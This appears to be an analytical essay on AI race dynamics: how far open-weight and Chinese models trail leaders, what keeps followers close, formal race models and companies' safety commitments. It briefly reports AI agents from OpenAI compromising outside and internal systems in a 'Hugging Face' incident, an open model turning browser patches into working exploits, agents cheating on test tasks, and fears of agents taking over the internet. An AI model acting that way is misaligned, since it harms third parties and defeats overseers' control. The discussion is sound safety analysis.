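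Some companies release their models' weights for anyone to download, while others sell access and keep the weights private. The gap between these *open-weight* and *closed* models is a rough guide to how far public AI trails the best AI on sale. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Comparison | Period or date | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
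| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese behind US models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months |

The general estimates use an index that combines many tests. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, one of the best open-weight models in the sample. It scored 151.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

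Chinese models have trailed the frontier by 4 to 14 months, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises results for visual reasoning and hacking, which suggest that the general index may understate how far followers trail on some tasks. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones.

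A model that lags by half a year can still do harm. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in the hacking comparison, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This supports the race models in which trailing developers can still do damage.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first model trained to reason at length, which OpenAI released in September 2024. They later took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the time needed to catch up has halved with each new kind of model.

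Cloutier and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding that the average lag has grown slightly, because they time how long followers take to reach a fixed target, while the leaders keep improving. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* But the best closed model had already reached 60.

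Comparisons of public models also leave out the time companies spend on a finished model before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If a company uses such a delay for safety tests, its lead looks smaller in public than it is. A narrow gap between public models therefore doesn't prove that the leader had no time for precautions.

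In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the nearest rival limits the leader, so the gaps among the top American companies matter more than the gap to open-weight models. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The margins of error overlap so much that the order is uncertain. OpenAI's scores rose by about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so its lead over Google equaled a little under three months of progress. Google's model was also two months older, so the companies may have been even closer than the scores suggest. None of the four had released the weights of these models, but this secrecy had not given any of them a long lead.

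### What keeps followers close

*Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It attributed differences in performance to computing power, progress shared across the industry and advantages specific to one company (MIT FutureTech, *3 Questions*, 2026). Among the best models, computing power used in training explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences. Companies' own methods matter more among weaker models.

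This suggests that publishing today's methods would do little to narrow the gaps between the leading companies. Methods could still be important, though. If good methods had already spread to every leading company, they couldn't explain why one is ahead, so computing power would still explain most of the differences.

Followers can match a leader's earlier performance with much less computing power than the leader used. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but the saving would be substantial even if that figure were far off.

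In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers where such savings come from and whether they could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Ho mainly argues that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

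Publishing methods often doesn't level the field. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's computing power and a secret method that doubles what each chip achieves, for an effective advantage of twentyfold. Publishing the method would reduce that advantage only to tenfold. If the follower had invented the method instead, keeping it secret would cut the leader's advantage to fivefold. Publishing it would bring the advantage back to tenfold, because the leader could use it too. Chinese companies that publish their methods may therefore be helping American companies stay ahead. Some methods favour the leader even when both sides have them. Ho gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs.

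If two developers have equal computing power, publishing the leader's method would remove its whole advantage. Openness about methods therefore has the most effect between developers with similar resources, which probably include the largest American companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals like these also leave a leader the least time for safety. Bostrom's argument may be right about them even if published methods aren't enough for a company with a tenth of their computing power to catch up.

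Followers can sometimes reproduce a method without a full publication. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make rivals work on it. But a follower still has to get the method working and then train a new model. If that training takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance.

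Spending on experiments gives some idea of how much followers can copy. A company that could adopt the leader's methods should need few experiments and use most of its research computing to train its final models. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, use less than half of their research computing for final training runs. These two followers evidently still have to work out for themselves what succeeds, even if they copy some methods.

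Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, and they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, after adjusting for living costs. Staff moves may therefore help the richer companies at least as much as the followers.

Distillation is more one-sided, because the follower learns from a stronger model that the leader paid to develop. Ho estimates from patchy evidence that it can make a follower's computing power several times as effective, though probably not ten times. It works less well for small models. For example, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 33.8 percent.

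Distillation requires access to a model but not to the methods behind it. A company that publishes nothing can still lose part of its lead by selling its best system, and it can protect the lead by keeping that system for internal use. It could also use the system to speed up its research, which Ho expects to matter more over the next few years. The gap could therefore widen even if followers could read every published method.

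Events in late 2026 may show what followers depend on most. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely, which could weaken American limits on chip sales. Later in November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described efforts by the US government and American AI companies to restrict chips and distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

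Restrictions on chips and distillation are tightening, but Moonshot would still have access to published methods. If it and other Chinese developers fall much further behind, that will be evidence that chips and distillation had been keeping them close. It will be harder to tell which mattered more, because both are being restricted at the same time.

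## How well the models fit AI companies

Most race models assume a finish line with one winner, a disaster that hurts every racer, and racers who know how far apart they are. They also treat each racer as a single decision-maker and represent how much it minds losing with one number. AI companies fit none of these assumptions, and how much this matters depends on the model.

### One finish line and one winner

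In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but there is no GDP race. For AI, the goal usually proposed is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would bring one. If it didn't, the losers might catch up later. They also argue that a catastrophe could come at many stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI.

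So far, AI companies have released one AI system after another, and several companies earn money at the same time. If this continues, the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues fit badly, because in all of these models the race ends when somebody wins. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model and Hörner's endless race don't have this problem.

Some evidence points the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, a small lead can grow by itself until nobody can catch up.

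A model with one winner may also describe people who believe the race will have one, even if they are wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American limits on chip sales to China partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

### Who a disaster would harm

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster affects all states equally. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 did not fit this assumption. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models also compromised parts of its own research systems. OpenAI's competitors were not among the victims.

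A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why this matters. Suppose a disaster costs only the company that causes it. The loser then gets 1 − e even if the winner has a disaster, so the laggard has no reason to overtake unless s − Δ is greater than 1 − e. The leader's safety level becomes

s = 1 − e + Δ, or 1 if this is greater than 1.

Closeness still reduces safety, but by less. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.7 instead of 0.4. Tied rivals stop cutting precautions at a safety level of 0.5 instead of dropping them all, because below that level winning is worth less than losing.

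If the harm falls entirely on outsiders and the company loses nothing from it, a leader has room to take some safety precautions but no selfish reason to take any. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would also race in this case, because the harm wouldn't threaten their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the rest of society's losses as well as their own.

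The Hugging Face accident falls between these two cases, since it harmed an outsider but OpenAI also lost time and computing power. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would hurt every AI company, so the models in which all developers share the harm from a disaster fit company leaders' fears better than they fit what has happened so far.

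### What companies know about the gap

A company may not know whether it is ahead, because its rivals have not yet released their newest models. Some promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for managing catastrophic risks, depend on whether the company is ahead of its competitors, but Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

The formula s = Δ/e therefore describes these companies less well than the versions in which each team knows only its own capability. The pacing model still applies, but restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its progress.

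OpenAI may be making the gap between AI companies easier to see. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. OpenAI hopes this will help establish a common measure of progress. If other companies did the same, they could check whether a rival was keeping to an agreed pace, but they might also discover that they were nearly tied.

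### Who decides, and whom they mind losing to

A company's staff may disagree with its strategy. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the disagreement isn't simply between managers and staff.

If safety decisions depend on such internal arguments, a company could become more careful after a resignation or a change of management, even if its lead stayed the same. This possibility makes all of the models harder to test, though it doesn't refute any of them.

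Models of races between countries also fit poorly when a country contains several AI companies that are racing one another. The United States can have a comfortable lead over China while its leading company has almost no lead over the next American one. A model with one decision-maker per country would then predict more caution than the companies can exercise without falling behind.

Enmity also differs between pairs of rivals. Anthropic argues that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in AI, and wants to avoid helping China's ruling party catch up. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, while democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

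In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival overtakes the leader if the leader's safety exceeds the gap between them divided by that rival's enmity. With several rivals, the one with the lowest ratio limits the leader's safety, and it may not be the nearest. Suppose one rival is a month behind with an enmity of 0.1, and another is seven months behind with an enmity of 0.9. The leader could take ten months of precautions without being overtaken by the nearer rival, but only about eight without being overtaken by the more distant one.

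The enmity that matters is therefore how much the laggard would mind losing. American statements about China are weak evidence of that. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", which at least suggests distrust.

### Shorter tests and clauses about rivals

The reports of shortened testing in 2025 mainly concern OpenAI. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. This fits the claim that closer races make developers cut safety corners, but the market for AI also grew in those years and more competitors arrived. Companies also automated some of their tests, so shorter reviews could be more efficient rather than less careful.

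Companies' safety frameworks are more explicit about competition. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause attracted criticism.

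In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's clause is closest to Polborn's model, in which a developer gains nothing by being stricter than the least careful one. The size of OpenAI's lead doesn't matter, because a distant rival could trigger the clause by releasing a dangerous system.

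Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

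In the July 2026 version, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive positions, but its specific commitments don't cover the case in the last row of the table below.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
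|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
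| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would strongly consider a pause |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it seems to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

The first row is similar to Armstrong and colleagues' rule, because full precautions come only with a long lead. The second row is more like pacing, in which each company's restraint depends on the other's. These are promises about future AI models, and whoever wrote them probably knows the theory, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

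Many outsiders regard the February change as a broken commitment, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. That conclusion would make pacing harder, because pacing requires each company to believe that its rivals will also hold back.

### Calls to slow down

Most proposals in late 2026 to slow AI development also included conditions about rivals. Anthropic promised to take only one step of Amodei's plan on its own, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next steps require agreement among companies and then among governments.

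Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that competition law could hinder an industry-wide agreement. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

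The pacing model predicts these conditions at intermediate levels of danger, where a company gains by slowing down only if its rival does too. But a company that never intended to slow down could state the same conditions. Fudenberg and Koh also cite some critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position or America's lead.

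Actual delays are better evidence. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. If AI now speeds up AI research, that wait gives up some of the benefit of being ahead.

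OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, so the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model without luck predicts that neither can delay much and still win. Both delayed, which could mean that luck matters, that the companies don't much mind losing to each other, or that they consider the danger great enough to slow down alone. OpenAI had also just had a serious accident, while Anthropic said it was not responding to a specific one.

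Caution may also help a company compete. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. If customers and staff prefer a careful company, a delay may set it back less than the models assume, and a close rival could be a reason to take more care. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. OpenAI would have less need for shared limits if caution always helped a company compete.

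### Are trailing companies less careful?

A simple comparison suggests that they are. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an *AI Safety Index* of seven companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed.

Researchers could also compare how often different companies' AI agents cheat on test tasks, but two models from the same company may behave very differently. Suppose a company's largest model cheats in 5 percent of test runs and its small model in 50 percent. The company's place in the race can't explain that difference, because it is the same for both models. The models' size, age or training method could explain it, and could also explain differences between companies.

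A laggard's models may also behave worse because the laggard has fewer resources, even if it hasn't gambled on safety. Suppose a leader and a laggard both devote 6 percent of their computing power to safety, but the leader has ten times as much computing power. The leader then does ten times as much safety work, although both are equally willing to give up speed for safety.

A company's culture also affects how much it prioritizes safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and they would probably have built a cautious company whether it was ahead or behind. Safety could also affect who leads the race, since reliable models would help a company get ahead if customers prefer agents that don't cheat.

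Cheating rates and safety grades also don't measure the precautions in the race models. A company's grade depends partly on what it publishes, and an agent's honesty in a test is weak evidence of how long its developer tested it or how well the developer secured its computers. OpenAI got the second-highest grade in 2025, but its agents caused the Hugging Face accident in 2026. With so few companies, and rankings that change slowly, a comparison at one date can't separate the effect of a company's position in the race from the effects of its other characteristics.

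### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four Cold War races, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private knowledge of capabilities.

| Case | Gap | Knowledge | Risk, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Large | Private | High |
| Space race | Small | Public | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |
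| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Small | Private | Low |

In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in the missile race and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief led the United States into a dangerous build-up. By 1961, the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of the gap can't explain most of the build-up, which came after the Americans knew they were ahead.

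The space race shows that a rival's public success can make a country hurry. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States launched its own four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't show that the Americans gave up safety to launch sooner. A failed launch would also have harmed mainly the country that attempted it, whereas a disaster in the model harms both competitors.

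Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries far behind joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they knew a race would be futile and preferred to share in peaceful nuclear technology. They also mention the threat of strong international retaliation, which could have deterred those countries however far behind they were. They explain North Korea's weapons programme by its high enmity. But if any country's decision to race or not can be explained by high or low enmity, North Korea's case can't count as evidence against the model.

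South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990, and no rival started a race in response. It is hard to see why this counts as a small gap with a capable leader, since the superpowers had thousands of weapons. The meaning of "risk" also changes, from the size of the build-up in the missile case to whether other countries reacted in this one.

Different examples could have supported a different table. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose scientists favoured performance over safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up. Anthrax from one of its laboratories killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk. This example is much closer to the trade-off in the model than a satellite launch is. Unlike the South African case, the programme was dangerous despite being highly secret.

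Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. As the estimates became more certain, the United States spent far more on the bomb and relatively less on safety. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it a much stronger reason to fear losing. The war could have changed its behaviour even if the scientists had remained just as uncertain.

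The cases illustrate the model but don't test it. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose races by a rule before looking at how they turned out, and measure risk the same way in each.

### What data would test the models

The most useful data would be each company's records of its safety decisions across many releases. For each release, researchers would need the planned length of testing, the actual length, any warnings from testers, and the company's estimate of its lead at the time. The planned length matters because a long test may mean that a company is careful or that its model is especially dangerous.

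Researchers could then look for patterns that distinguish the models.

| Pattern | Model it would support |
|---|---|
| A leader shortens its tests when its nearest rival catches up | Armstrong and colleagues |
| A company some way behind takes the most risk, then becomes more careful when it draws level | Stafford and colleagues |
| A leader slows until its rival draws level, then both keep to a slower pace | Fudenberg and Koh |
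| Companies relax their safeguards to match the least careful one, whatever their positions | Polborn |

A surprise release by a rival would provide a natural experiment. If a company shortened an existing test schedule within days of the release, a change in its culture or resources would be an unlikely explanation. However, the release would change what the company knew about the gap between it and its rival, but might not change the gap itself, because the rival may have had the model for months. To separate the effect of the gap from the effect of learning about it, researchers would need to know when the rival finished training the model.

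A sudden restriction on one company's chips would be a better test of how the gap between companies affects their behavior, especially if researchers compared its closest unrestricted rivals with those further away in the race.

Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could collect these records in the same format and publish them after a delay, so that competitors don't learn about current models. The evaluators would also need to record cases where a company considered cutting a test but decided against it, which rarely become public.
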